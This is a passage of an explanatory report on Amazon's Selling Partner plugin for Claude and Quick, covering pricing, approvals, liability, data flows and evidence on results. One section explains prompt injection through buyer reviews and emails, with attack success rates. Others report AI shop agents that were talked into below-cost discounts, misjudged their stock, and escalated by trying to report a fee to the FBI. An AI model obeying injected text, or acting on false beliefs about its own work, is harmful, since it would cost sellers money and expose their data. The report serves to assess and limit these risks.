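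Amazon very probably uses MCP for the Selling Partner plugin, as it already does for advertising. Anthropic's *Connectors directory* is a catalogue of MCP servers, so MCP is the normal way for an outside service to connect to Claude. The most specific evidence is 張's advice that sellers use the official "Selling Partner Connector (MCP)". No Amazon or Anthropic page was found that confirms that name or the plugin's use of MCP.

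Both names could be right, because in Anthropic's products a plugin is a package that can combine connectors with written instructions for particular jobs. The Selling Partner Connector may be the part that exchanges data with Amazon, and the rest of the plugin may be instructions for using it.

### From a question to a price change

Suppose the bottle seller asks Claude on 1 November whether the steel bottles will last until the next shipment arrives on the 20th. Claude receives the question along with the list of Amazon's tools. It picks the stock tool and writes a request containing the bottle's product code. The Claude app sends this request to Amazon's server with the seller's token. The server checks that the token is valid and covers stock data, then returns the stock count, 410.

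Claude can't answer from that number alone, so it requests recent sales figures, which show that 20 bottles sell a day. The stock will last about 20 days, and the shipment is 19 days away. Claude replies that the new bottles should arrive when about 30 are left.

The seller finds this too close and writes, "Raise the price from $25 to $26 until the shipment arrives." Claude prepares a request to the pricing tool with the product code and the new price. The seller approves it, Amazon processes the change and the server returns a confirmation. Before approving, the seller should check the product code as well as the price, because "the steel bottle" might match three different sizes.

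The words "until the shipment arrives" may have no effect. A single request changes the price once, so it will stay at $26 after the 20th unless the seller lowers it or has set up an automation to do so.

Amazon may instead have built the plugin so that Claude passes the whole question to Seller Assistant and receives a finished answer. Westmoreland writes that the plugin brings "Seller Assistant's intelligence" into other tools, which could describe this design. Since Seller Assistant runs on Claude models, one Claude model would then be sending questions to another. Sellers can catch mistakes more easily if Claude receives the raw figures, because they can ask to see them and check the calculation. If Claude receives only a conclusion, it may repeat an error because it lacks the data to detect it.

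### What the plugin can read and change

The plugin can read a seller's listings, current performance, stock levels and sales analytics, according to 張. Both she and Wheatley mention that it can change prices and listings. Wheatley also writes that the assistant can act in the account as the seller would in Seller Central. Taken literally, that would include shipments, refunds and perhaps advertising, but he doesn't mention any of these. Sellers who need more than price and listing changes may want to check what the plugin supports before relying on it.

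Inside Seller Central, the assistant works mainly with Amazon's data. Claude and Quick can also draw on the seller's other records, which may change the answer. With Amazon's data alone, the answer was that 30 bottles would be left. If the seller has connected an email account, though, the assistant might find a supplier's message saying that the shipment will be five days late. The bottles would then run out around 21 November, four days before the new ones arrive.

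Nova points out that Amazon also doesn't hold a seller's cost of goods, freight, duties or VAT treatment, so the plugin can't calculate profit after those costs. But a seller can supply them by connecting accounting software to the same assistant or pasting in a list of costs.

Say the accounts contain an invoice for 900 bottles at $12 each and a separate bill of $1,350 for freight and duty. The second bill adds $1.50 to the cost of each bottle:

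$25.00 price – $3.75 Amazon fee – $5.00 fulfilment – $13.50 bottle and freight = $2.75 profit

Without the freight bill, the profit looked like $4.25. The seller had set a price floor of $22.36 to guarantee $2 a bottle, but that price would actually leave about 50 cents.

An assistant can get this wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Accounting records usually list invoices and payments, while Amazon's data lists products, and the supplier's code for the bottle may not match the seller's. If the assistant spreads the freight bill over the wrong products, the profit figure will be wrong but still look exact to the cent. Giving the assistant a short table of product costs that the seller has checked once is safer than asking it to work them out from invoices each time.

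### Choosing between Quick and Claude

Quick is easier to start with. It doesn't have the reported waitlist, and sellers can sign up with an existing Amazon login and don't need an AWS account, according to AWS's *Start using Amazon Quick for free in minutes* (2026). Even the free plan connects to Slack, email and the accounting program QuickBooks. With Quick, the seller's data goes to another Amazon product, while the Claude version sends it to a system outside Amazon's control.

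Two weeks before the plugin launched, Amazon added scheduled tasks and monitoring agents to Quick that run in the cloud. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls* (2026) explains that these tasks and agents deliver results to the user's feed even when the user's laptop is closed. The feed has a daily briefing that refreshes three times a day. A seller might use a scheduled task to get a low-stock report each morning or a reminder to lower the bottle price on 20 November. It is less clear whether a task could change the price itself, because Amazon says sellers approve each action the plugin takes.

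Heavy users of Quick may run into its limits. AWS measures use in "agent hours", the time the AI spends working on a request. Time spent waiting for an outside tool to respond generally counts, and so do reports that run automatically. A stock report that takes six minutes every morning would use three hours a month. AWS lists monthly allowances of one to 18 hours per user for the plans aimed at larger organisations, but no figure for the Free or Plus plans. Users on those two plans can upgrade or turn on paid extra use, listed at $3 an hour.

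Claude makes more sense for a seller who already works in it and has connected other services to it, since moving to Quick would mean setting up those connections again and learning a different assistant. For a seller who uses neither, Quick is currently the simpler choice, especially with a free year on offer.

### The free year of Quick Plus

The free year that Amazon announced with the plugin covers three users per seller account, and sellers can claim it until 31 December. Rijo puts the value at up to $720, which matches AWS's price of $20 per user per month with annual billing:

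3 users × $20 × 12 months = $720

With monthly billing, the price is $25 per user, and the same year would cost $900. The free plan includes chat, research, simple automations and connections to other software. Plus adds shared workspaces, user management, and extensions for web browsers and Microsoft 365, and it raises storage from 1 GB to 10 GB per user. A seller who works alone gets $240 of value at the annual rate, perhaps less in practice, because many of the extra features are for teams.

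The offer covers more countries than the plugin. A seller who trades only in Germany can claim the free year but can't yet connect an Amazon account, and part of the year may pass before that changes. Waiting until late December to claim it would waste less of the year. Three users who stayed on at today's annual rate would pay $720 for the next year, so all sellers have reason to check what happens when the free one ends.

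### How it compares with earlier connectors

Sellers could already connect their accounts to Claude through the Selling Partner API, but using it directly requires some programming experience, according to Amazon's *Onboarding as a Developer*. The data-integration company Airbyte offers a Python package that gives AI agents access to orders, finances and catalogue data (*Amazon-Seller-Partner*), but it suits developers more than shopkeepers.

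Other firms do the technical work for the seller. The seller authorises the firm's application, which collects data through the API and organises it. An MCP server then makes the data available to an AI assistant. Windsor.ai's *Connect Amazon Seller Central to Claude* advertises a connection that takes minutes, requires no code and lets sellers take actions from a Claude chat. Nova compares thirteen servers, including its own server, Amazon's advertising server and free open-source projects. It relied mostly on competitors' documentation and didn't test their products on live accounts.

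| Connector | Works with | Changes to the account | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's plugin | Amazon Quick; Claude in beta | Prices and listings, with approval | No stated fee |
| Nova | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and others | Prices and listings, with confirmation | From $49 a month |
| DataDoe | Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and others | Yes, with preview and approval | One paid plan |
| Seller Labs | Claude and ChatGPT | Some actions | Free below $2,000 a month in Amazon revenue |

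These firms mainly sell convenience. MarTech Series' *DataDoe Launches Amazon Data MCP for Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor*, which is based on company material, describes teams that export files, copy numbers between reports and explain each metric before an assistant can answer a basic question. Amazon's plugin now removes much of that work for US sellers, so a firm whose connector only fetches stock levels and edits listings will find it hard to keep charging them.

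Better preparation of the data is a stronger selling point. Some Amazon figures give the wrong total if an assistant adds them up. If shoppers search for "steel water bottle" 1,000 times and three of the seller's products appear in the results, the report shows 1,000 searches for each product. Adding them gives 3,000, three times the true demand. Nova says that such mistakes overstate demand by about 2.4 times, and that its server removes the duplicates before the assistant sees them. Nova has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but the error is real and easy for a language model to make. Amazon could add the same protection to its plugin, and may already have.

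Third-party connectors also cover more countries and assistants. Nova's *Amazon Seller Central MCP server* advertises 23 Amazon marketplaces, two years of past data and a single view of several seller accounts, which is useful for agencies. Part of this lead will disappear if Amazon expands the plugin as promised, but the connectors' independence from Amazon is an advantage that will last longer. For example, Seller Labs suggests asking Claude whether Amazon underpaid the seller last week, and a seller may prefer an answer that doesn't come from Amazon.

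The comparison page Nova published after the plugin's launch said that its connector never changed prices. A newer page, Nova's *The Amazon Seller Central MCP server for your AI*, says the connector can now change prices after an administrator confirms. It also presents Nova to sellers who already use Amazon's plugin as a way to add their costs and other accounts.

These firms compete with Amazon while depending on it for data. Amazon announced that from 31 January 2026 it would charge outside developers an annual subscription, plus a monthly fee based on how many data requests they make. A firm that serves many small sellers may have to raise its prices to cover these charges, while Amazon offers a basic connection for no stated fee.

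Sellers choosing a third-party connector should also look at who has checked it. Anthropic reviews the "verified" connectors in its directory for security, reliability and compatibility, while "community" connectors pass only automated checks. Some firms instead ask users to paste a web address into Claude's settings, which can bypass the directory. Collecting data without Amazon's permission is riskier. 張 mentions that Amazon's systems flagged some sellers as bots and placed their accounts under observation after they extracted data from Seller Central themselves.

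### Changes since the launch

At the launch, Wheatley reported that the plugin would reach other countries "in the coming weeks" and that Amazon had promised to support more assistants. Six weeks later, on 4 November, 張 still described the plugin as a beta for US stores with a waitlist, and told Taiwanese sellers that most of them couldn't get access yet. The newer, undated Nova page also lists only US stores, with Claude still in beta.

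Amazon does not appear to have since announced an end to the Claude beta or support for another country or assistant. Sellers outside the US stores, and those who prefer ChatGPT or Gemini, still need a third-party connector.

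## Who approves actions, who answers for them, and where the data goes

Amazon has assured sellers that they stay in control of what the plugin does. Wheatley reports that sellers approve each action before it happens, and Rijo says the same about the September release in general. But Rijo also asks who approves the actions taken while sellers sleep.

### Approval before each action or once in advance

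Westmoreland writes that workflows "execute routine tasks", such as restocking and price adjustments, and respond even when the seller isn't logged in. If a workflow changes a price at 3 a.m., the seller must have given permission earlier, unless the workflow first sends a request to the seller's phone and waits for a reply. Most likely, the seller approves the workflow once, during setup, and the guardrails set the limits of that approval.

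張's description of workflows that act after approval fits this arrangement, but it also fits a queue of proposed changes that the seller reviews each morning. With a queue, the software would have to check a rival's price again before matching it, in case an overnight discount had ended. Until Amazon says which one it uses, sellers should assume that letting a workflow act means approving everything within its limits.

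The evidence suggests that the plugin requires sellers to approve each action. 張 tells sellers to check that the approval setting is on, and tells cautious sellers to choose "answers only", which leaves every change to them. But sellers may be able to turn the approval setting off. Claude also has its own permissions for connectors, which let a user allow a tool once or always. A seller who picks "always" for the pricing tool approves later price changes in advance, unless Amazon adds a separate check.

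Permission is looser still in ordinary conversations with Seller Assistant. PYMNTS's *Amazon Upgrades AI From Chatbot to Business Partner* describes the pesticide example from 2025, in which the assistant fixes a listing only with approval. On its product page, Amazon also promises action "with permission from the seller". But Matt Bertrand, a seller quoted on the same page, says the assistant suggests a fix "or just handles it on its own". He may regard his request for help as permission. If Amazon does too, a seller who writes "sort out the problem with this listing" could be approving a change without having seen it.

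The size of an action also affects how easily a seller can check it. "Raise the bottle to $26" is one change that takes a few seconds to check. "Carry out the restocking plan" might include twelve shipments and four price cuts, and one click could approve them all. Sellers who want control over a plan should ask the assistant to list the changes, then approve each one separately.

### What the audit trail records

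Westmoreland promises "full audit trails" for workflows, and 張 describes a complete record of every action. Neither lists what an entry contains, and the record's usefulness depends on that.

Suppose the bottle seller finds the entry "03:10, steel bottle, $25.00 to $22.36". The seller can use it to restore the old price, but it doesn't explain the cut. To do that, the entry would also need the rival's price at 03:10, the instruction that applied at the time and any remembered goal the assistant relied on. It should store copies of these, because a link would show the current instruction, which the seller may have rewritten since.

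In an account with several users, the seller also needs to know who or what made the change. The owner might have approved it in Claude, an employee might have made it in Seller Central, or a workflow might have made it automatically. Amazon hasn't said whether a single record covers all of these or how long it keeps the entries.

A record of actions also can't show what the assistant failed to do. If a restocking workflow misreads the stock count and never places an order, the log may have no entry, and the seller learns of the error when the bottles run out. A useful log would therefore include checks that led to no action, at least for restocking.

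Amazon keeps this record, although it might be the other party in a dispute about a faulty change. Sellers can protect themselves by saving a daily copy of their prices and stock levels. Many already download reports with this data for accounting.

### Who answers for a mistake

The most specific terms in circulation come second-hand from 張, who repeats in Chinese what Kuudo, a firm with an online guide to the plugin, quotes from the plugin's description. Under these terms, the seller is responsible for every action the agent takes, whether or not the seller personally initiated it. Withdrawing the plugin's access doesn't reverse actions it has already carried out. No public copy of the original terms has turned up, so the translation could hide important details of the English wording.

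Most sellers would expect to answer for a change they asked for and approved. If Claude adds a claim to a listing that the bottle keeps drinks hot for 24 hours, and the seller approves it without testing it, the seller has to deal with the returns and complaints. Read literally, the words "whether or not" would also cover a price change that Claude made to the wrong bottle, or one that nobody requested. They might also cover a fault in Amazon's part of the plugin, though an arbitrator could read them more narrowly.

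Withdrawing access is still the right first step when something goes wrong, because it stops further requests. The seller then has to repair the account by hand, since withdrawing access doesn't change a $19 price back or cancel sales of bottles at that price. Workflows run inside Seller Central, so disconnecting Claude may not stop them, and the seller should pause them separately.

These terms are consistent with how Amazon treats AI elsewhere. Under Amazon's *AI disclaimer* for a different service for sellers in India, sellers confirm that they have reviewed all the generated content and verified that it is correct. Amazon accepts no liability for errors in it or for the outcome of using it. That disclaimer covers text and answers, which sellers can read before using, but they may have no chance to review an action taken by a workflow, so the same principle is harsher there.

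Amazon's general contract with US sellers covers selling, advertising, Fulfillment by Amazon and the Selling Partner API. It has long made sellers responsible for anything done under their password. An assistant that signs in with a token doesn't use the password, which may be one reason the plugin needs its own terms.

A seller who blames Amazon for a loss also has limited ways to seek compensation. In a notice about changes to the contract, Amazon refers to its existing binding arbitration rules and class action waiver. If the same software fault cost a thousand sellers $3,000 each, they would ordinarily have to bring separate claims, and many would decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

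### Data that stays with Amazon

Westmoreland writes that Seller Assistant keeps seller data within Amazon's infrastructure and never shares it outside the company. The product is built on Anthropic's models, which Bedrock runs on Amazon's own cloud. According to AWS's documentation, Bedrock is designed so that the companies that make the models can't see customers' requests or the answers.

Her promise is about outsiders and doesn't cover who inside Amazon can use the data. Some sellers may care more about internal use, because Amazon competes with them in the same store.

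The Quick version of the plugin sends account data to another Amazon service, so no additional company receives it. But if a seller connects Slack, email and QuickBooks to Quick, Amazon's systems also hold records that its store never had. Amazon's contracts and internal access rules determine whether its retail staff could see those records, so the terms for Quick deserve as much attention as those for Claude.

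### Data that goes to Claude

When a seller uses the plugin with Claude, account data leaves Amazon's control. According to the terms that 張 repeats from Kuudo, the terms and privacy policy of the seller's AI assistant then apply to the data, and Amazon isn't responsible for what the assistant does with it. Westmoreland's promise about Seller Assistant therefore doesn't cover sales data that Claude has received.

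The rules on whether Anthropic may train new models on a seller's chats depend on the seller's Claude plan. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its terms for the Free, Pro and Max plans so that users choose whether to allow this. Its business plans, Team and Enterprise, follow separate commercial terms.

| Claude plan | Training on chats | How long Anthropic keeps data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free, Pro or Max, training allowed | Yes | Up to five years |
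| Free, Pro or Max, training refused | No, with exceptions such as safety reviews | Generally up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat |
| Team or Enterprise | Not by default | Generally up to 30 days after deletion; Enterprise customers can set their own period |

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic can keep chats longer, for up to two years, if it flags them for breaking its rules. It may have revised any of these terms since, so sellers should read the current version before connecting an account.

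A one-person business could easily end up under consumer terms instead of business terms, because Anthropic treats Claude Pro as a consumer plan even though it is paid and even if the seller uses it only for work. To keep its data out of model training, the seller would have to opt out in the privacy settings or move to a business plan.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also excluded raw connector content from training, but content copied into the conversation could be included. Under that policy, stock records fetched through the plugin would be excluded, but a list of product costs pasted into the chat could be used. It is less clear whether a stock figure could be used once Claude has repeated it in an answer.

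Seller Assistant also shares memory with Claude. If Claude writes "since you plan to clear the steel bottles by March", that plan is now in a Claude chat as well as in Amazon's memory, and removing it from one wouldn't remove it from the other. Disconnecting the plugin would stop Claude from fetching new figures, but the old ones would stay in the chat history until the seller deleted them.

張 advises sellers to keep sensitive figures such as margins and purchase costs out of the assistant for now. This is safe advice, but it rules out the profit calculation that makes an outside assistant more useful than Seller Central. A seller could share the resulting minimum price and keep the invoices private. With freight included, the bottle costs $13.50 and must sell for at least $24.12 to earn $2. Claude can keep the price at or above $24.12 without seeing the supplier's name, the order size or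 the bill.

Amazon says that outside software authorised by a seller can use the Selling Partner API to read customer data, orders, returns and payments. The plugin reportedly has narrower access, covering listings, performance, stock and sales analytics, which should not require buyers' names or addresses. A seller who pastes a customer's complaint into Claude for help with a reply can still send those details by accident, though deleting them first takes only a few seconds.

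### What Amazon can see in return

The assistant also sends data to Amazon. In the usual design of the Model Context Protocol, Amazon's server receives only the requests that the assistant sends to its tools, so it can't read the rest of the conversation or open the seller's email.

A seller might ask Claude, "My bottles cost $13.50 with freight. Can I afford to go down to $24.50 this week?" If Claude does the calculation and the seller approves the change, Claude needs to send Amazon's server only the product code and the new price. The plugin may instead pass the whole question to Seller Assistant, in which case Amazon also learns what the bottles cost the seller.

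Even in the first design, an assistant may include more in a request than it needs to. It might search Amazon's data for "bottles to discount because the supplier is raising prices", which would reveal the supplier's plans to Amazon. Claude lets users see the requests it sends to a connector, so a worried seller can check a few.

### When strangers write the text the assistant reads

Much of the text in a seller's account comes from other people. Buyers write reviews and messages, and rivals write the listings that the assistant compares. If the seller connects an email account to Claude, anyone who knows the address can add to what Claude reads.

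A language model receives the seller's instructions and this outside text as one long passage. Developers train it to treat the seller's words as instructions and the rest as information, but it can confuse the two. Someone can exploit this by writing text meant to change what the assistant does, which is called prompt injection.

The danger grows as the assistant is given more access. An assistant that only summarises reviews might produce a misleading summary, but one that can also change prices might make a harmful change, and one connected to email might reveal private figures. The problem could easily arise in Amazon's example of a workflow that responds to a falling star rating, because finding out why a rating fell means reading reviews written by strangers.

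Anthropic published test results for this in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The security firm Gray Swan ran the tests, using only especially strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6% of cases when the attacker had ten attempts, and in 63% when the attacker had a hundred. Opus 4.5 did better than its competitors at the time. With a hundred attempts, attackers succeeded in 87.8% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 92% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

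If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured result was much lower, which suggests that Claude consistently resisted some attacks and was weak against others. The single-attempt figure understates a seller's risk if a determined person can keep trying, and anyone who can message the account can do that. Few reviews contain an attack, so the hundred-attempt figure probably overstates the risk in everyday use.

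Extra safeguards around the model help. In the same month, Anthropic reported that with its latest protections, an attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded about 1% of the time against Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's browser extension. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and none of these tests involved Seller Assistant or the plugin, so they give only a rough idea of the risk to a seller.

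Sellers can limit the harm without understanding the attacks. A workflow that reads reviews doesn't need permission to change prices. A price floor enforced by separate software holds even if a review misleads the model. Sellers can also disconnect their email from Claude while it works on customer messages. Approval is a weaker protection than it seems, because a misled assistant may give a plausible reason for the change it proposes.

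### How carefully people check

Both approval and the liability terms assume that sellers examine what they approve. Recent experiments give reason to doubt that they do, particularly when a suggestion is wrong but plausible.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people were given short reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even though it was often wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved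 results, but accuracy still depended on whether the assistant was right.

Those were puzzles, and a seller with money at stake might take more care. But professionals made a similar mistake in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland and colleagues with 758 management consultants. In one task, consultants advised a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed the task so that the figures appeared to support the wrong answer, and the interviews contained the information needed to correct it. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. A seller would face a similar problem if the sales figures seemed to support a price cut but the real cause of poor sales was in a supplier's email.

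Neither experiment followed people for months, and habits can change with practice. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how programmers supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A seller whose workflow runs overnight can't supervise it this way, because they can't interrupt it until morning.

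Amazon's claim that sellers accept more than 90% of recommendations doesn't show how many they checked first. The reasons it gives with each suggestion may also help less than they appear to. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before accepting an answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs less, which may explain why few companies build them into products.

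Sellers can do something similar by writing down their own price before they open the assistant's suggestion. Doing this for every change would take too long, so it makes sense to save it for the expensive ones. A seller with ten minutes a day for approvals can give 40 requests 15 seconds each. If guardrails safely handle 36 of them, the other four get two and a half minutes each, enough to look up the rival's price and check the cost of the bottle.

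## What is known about use and results

Amazon has published figures on how many sellers use Seller Assistant and how often they accept its suggestions, but not on whether those sellers earn more or work less. No independent test of the assistant has turned up. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which other AI agents ran small shops or set prices in competition with each other.

### How many sellers use it

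Westmoreland writes that Seller Assistant's capabilities have reached more than 90% of Amazon's sellers worldwide, in their own languages. This figure measures availability, so it includes sellers who have never opened the assistant. She doesn't say which capabilities the figure covers. Amazon launched several of the more advanced capabilities in one or two countries first, so some of these sellers may have only the basic version.

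Amazon's *Small Business Empowerment Report* (2026), published in April, gives the most exact usage figure, more than 230,000 monthly users. A companion Amazon post dates that figure to 2025. In September, Westmoreland wrote of "hundreds of thousands of active users", which Rijo notes is less precise. That phrase could describe 230,000 people or 800,000, and "active" could mean once a week or once a quarter.

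Digital Commerce 360 counts at least 2 million Amazon sellers. If 90% of them have access, 230,000 monthly users would be about 13% of those 1.8 million sellers. The estimate is rough, because many seller accounts are dormant and one business may have several users. But it suggests that most sellers with access didn't use the assistant in a typical month in 2025.

張 also reports that, according to Amazon, 90% of sellers already use outside AI tools. She doesn't say how many sellers were asked, how the question was worded or what counted as use, and no published method has been found. The figure could include sellers who once asked ChatGPT to shorten a product title as well as those who run a whole account through a paid connector, though only the latter have much need for Amazon's plugin.

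If both figures are roughly right, far more sellers have tried other companies' AI than use Amazon's own in a given month. That would give Amazon a good reason to bring Seller Assistant into Claude.

### What an acceptance rate can hide

Westmoreland also reports that sellers accept the assistant's recommendations more than 90% of the time. Amazon gave the same figure for 2025. EMARKETER's *Amazon uses AI to make its marketplace more efficient* reports the same figure for a different tool, which 1.3 million sellers have used to draft product listings. Because "more than 90%" could mean 91% or 99%, these figures don't show whether acceptance has risen or fallen as the assistant has taken on harder work.

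Amazon doesn't explain how it calculates the rate. If the bottle seller writes "lower the price to $24" and the assistant asks for confirmation, the seller will almost always say yes. If Amazon counts that as an accepted recommendation, the rate partly measures whether the assistant understood the request.

The acceptance rate also depends on whether ignored suggestions are counted. If the assistant made 1,000 suggestions and sellers accepted 450, rejected 50 and ignored 500, the rate would be 90% of the suggestions they answered but only 45% of all suggestions.

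Even with a clear definition, one overall rate mixes small decisions with large ones. In this invented example, the trivial suggestions are things like filling in a missing colour, and the weighty ones are price cuts and stock orders:

| Type of suggestion | Made | Accepted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Weighty | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Sellers here turn down more than four in ten of the suggestions that affect their income most, and the total still comes to 90%.

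Nor does accepting a suggestion make it a good one. Suppose each of the 784 trivial changes is worth $1. Of the 116 weighty ones, 86 earn $50 each and 30 lose $200 each:

$784 + $4,300 – $6,000 = –$916

These sellers accepted 90% of the advice and lost money as a result. People also tend to accept wrong suggestions that sound plausible, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the advice was right. Amazon could use its records to publish separate acceptance rates for advice on prices, stock and listings, along with the share of accepted changes that sellers reversed within a month.

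### What sellers report

Almost all the favourable accounts come from sellers Amazon chose to feature. Matt Bertrand, co-founder of The Lab Stockroom, says on Amazon's product page that opening a support case used to take him 15 minutes and now takes 30 to 45 seconds. The assistant gathers the details, writes the case and sends it to the right team.

Others use it mainly to look things up. Christine Krogue, who founded Smart Sheep, asks it how many units she will sell this week and says she gets "solid answers". Kyle Yamamoto, co-founder of the pet supplement company Vital Pet Life, uses it to study subscription sales and find products incurring long-term storage fees. He also asks it about Amazon tools he hasn't tried.

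All these accounts predate the September upgrade, so they don't cover its lasting memory or its workflows. They also give few checkable results. Krogue's forecasts would be easy to test, for example by writing down the assistant's forecast every Monday for three months and comparing it with actual sales. A seller could do this at no cost before letting a workflow order stock.

SellsLetter's *Amazon's New Seller Assistant Gatekeeper* (2026) summarises a Reddit complaint about the same task that Bertrand praises. The seller had to go through the assistant to reach human support. The assistant wrongly concluded that the seller had no inventory, although the account showed stock in Amazon's warehouses. After the seller corrected it, the assistant asked for a name and email address that Amazon already had. The seller counted about 15 extra steps before reaching a person.

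This is weak evidence, since SellsLetter generalises from one post and its comments. But both accounts could be accurate. The assistant saves time when it identifies the problem correctly, but otherwise the seller has to argue with it first. The stock error would also be more serious in a restocking workflow, where it might trigger an unnecessary shipment.

There is little more on Amazon's own forum. A saved copy of Amazon's thread on the 2025 upgrade shows 352 views and three replies, none about Seller Assistant. One seller asked about refund rules. Another wrote the other two replies, praising a service that connects sellers with human specialists and asking when it would cover every topic.

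No survey or detailed account from a seller using the September version's workflows or plugin has turned up. 張's column offers advice but no trial results, and she has a commercial interest in the subject because she sells account-management services. The Claude plugin still had a waitlist in November. Sellers also have good reason not to experiment with automatic pricing just before Christmas, so useful accounts may not appear until 2027.

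### Sales, hours and jobs

According to Amazon's report, American sellers averaged more than $375,000 in sales in 2025, up nearly 30% from 2024, and the number of sellers with more than $1 million in sales rose 36%. Amazon presents these figures alongside its AI tools but doesn't claim that the tools caused the growth.

The average may also overstate how much a typical seller grew. Amazon's worldwide revenue from seller services rose only about 10% in 2025, from $156 billion to $172 billion. Fees don't follow sales exactly, and the two figures cover different countries, but the gap between them is large. If many small sellers left the store or were no longer counted, the average would rise even if nobody sold more.

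GEN-Y Hitch, an Indiana maker of towing equipment, is the report's most detailed case. Its Amazon sales grew 35% in 2025 to more than $5 million. Ryan Cramer, who manages the Amazon business, says AI tools multiply his time by 20. The only task with before-and-after times is writing a listing, which used to take 30 to 45 minutes and now takes under five, making it at least six to nine times faster. That saving comes from Amazon's listing tools, which are separate from Seller Assistant.

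Speeding up one task raises total output by less, because that task is only part of the week's work. If Cramer spent ten of his 40 hours on listings and now does them nine times faster, he saves about nine hours. He could then do about 29% more work overall, which is valuable but far less than a 20-fold increase. GEN-Y Hitch also hired him as its first full-time Amazon manager that year, which may explain part of the growth.

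The effect on jobs is just as unclear. At GEN-Y Hitch, one person handles hundreds of products, their advertising and expansion abroad. Otherwise, the company might have hired a second person or not expanded. Agencies that manage sellers' accounts could be affected sooner, because much of their work is the repetitive kind that workflows take over. 張 expects people to move from watching the system to approving what the AI does. An agency could then handle more accounts with the same staff, but its clients might ask why they still pay for the routine work. No measurement of either effect has been found.

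The best available test of AI advice for small businesses is a trial in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs a business adviser built on GPT-4 that they could consult over WhatsApp. The rest received an ordinary business guide. After several months, the adviser had made no difference to average revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial gained more than 15%, while weaker ones did roughly 8% to 10% worse.

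Seller Assistant runs on newer models and has access to the seller's accounts, so it might do better than the tool tested in Kenya. But a few success stories can't show whether it helps sellers in general, because Amazon tends to feature growing businesses, and those were the ones that benefited in Kenya. Amazon could run a similar trial by admitting sellers from the Claude waitlist at random and comparing their profits with those of sellers still waiting.

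### AI agents that run a shop

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was mainly a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop.

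Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful goods, but it lost money, and the value of the business fell from about $1,000 to below $800. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. It agreed that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all its customers worked there. It announced that it would end the discount, but was offering it again within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

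The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer Claude models and gave the agent better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to a new procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI agent, acting as its chief executive, helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

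A version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did much worse. Reporters persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

Some of these failures would not happen on an Amazon seller's account. Shoppers there can't bargain with the software that sets the price, and a price floor would have stopped the sales below cost. But limits like these only block bad actions. They wouldn't have made Claudius accept the $100 offer, and a seller's workflow with perfect limits could still miss good opportunities.

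Office shops are too small and unusual for close comparisons between models, so Andon Labs also built a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The model had to email suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash over many simulated months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and goods over five runs. One person who tried the same task for five hours finished with $844.

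Individual runs varied widely around the average. In its worst run, Claude sold nothing and ended with $476, less than it started with. In another failed run, the model believed its orders had arrived before they had. When it couldn't find the goods, it decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The researchers found no clear link between these breakdowns and when a model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

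Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025, with a full simulated year, dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Each model again started with $500:

| Model | Released | Average balance after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | $1,473 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |

Progress was fast, and much stronger models have come out since. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the same year, and even Opus 4.6 made only about an eighth of that.

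Each simulated agent ran the whole business for a year without help, which is harder than watching one threshold. But a vending machine holds a few dozen products and a mistake costs little, while a seller may have hundreds of products and tens of thousands of dollars in stock. A narrow workflow with a spending limit should be much more reliable than these agents. The experiments are a better guide to what might happen if a seller combined many workflows and stopped checking them.

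### Pricing agents that compete with each other

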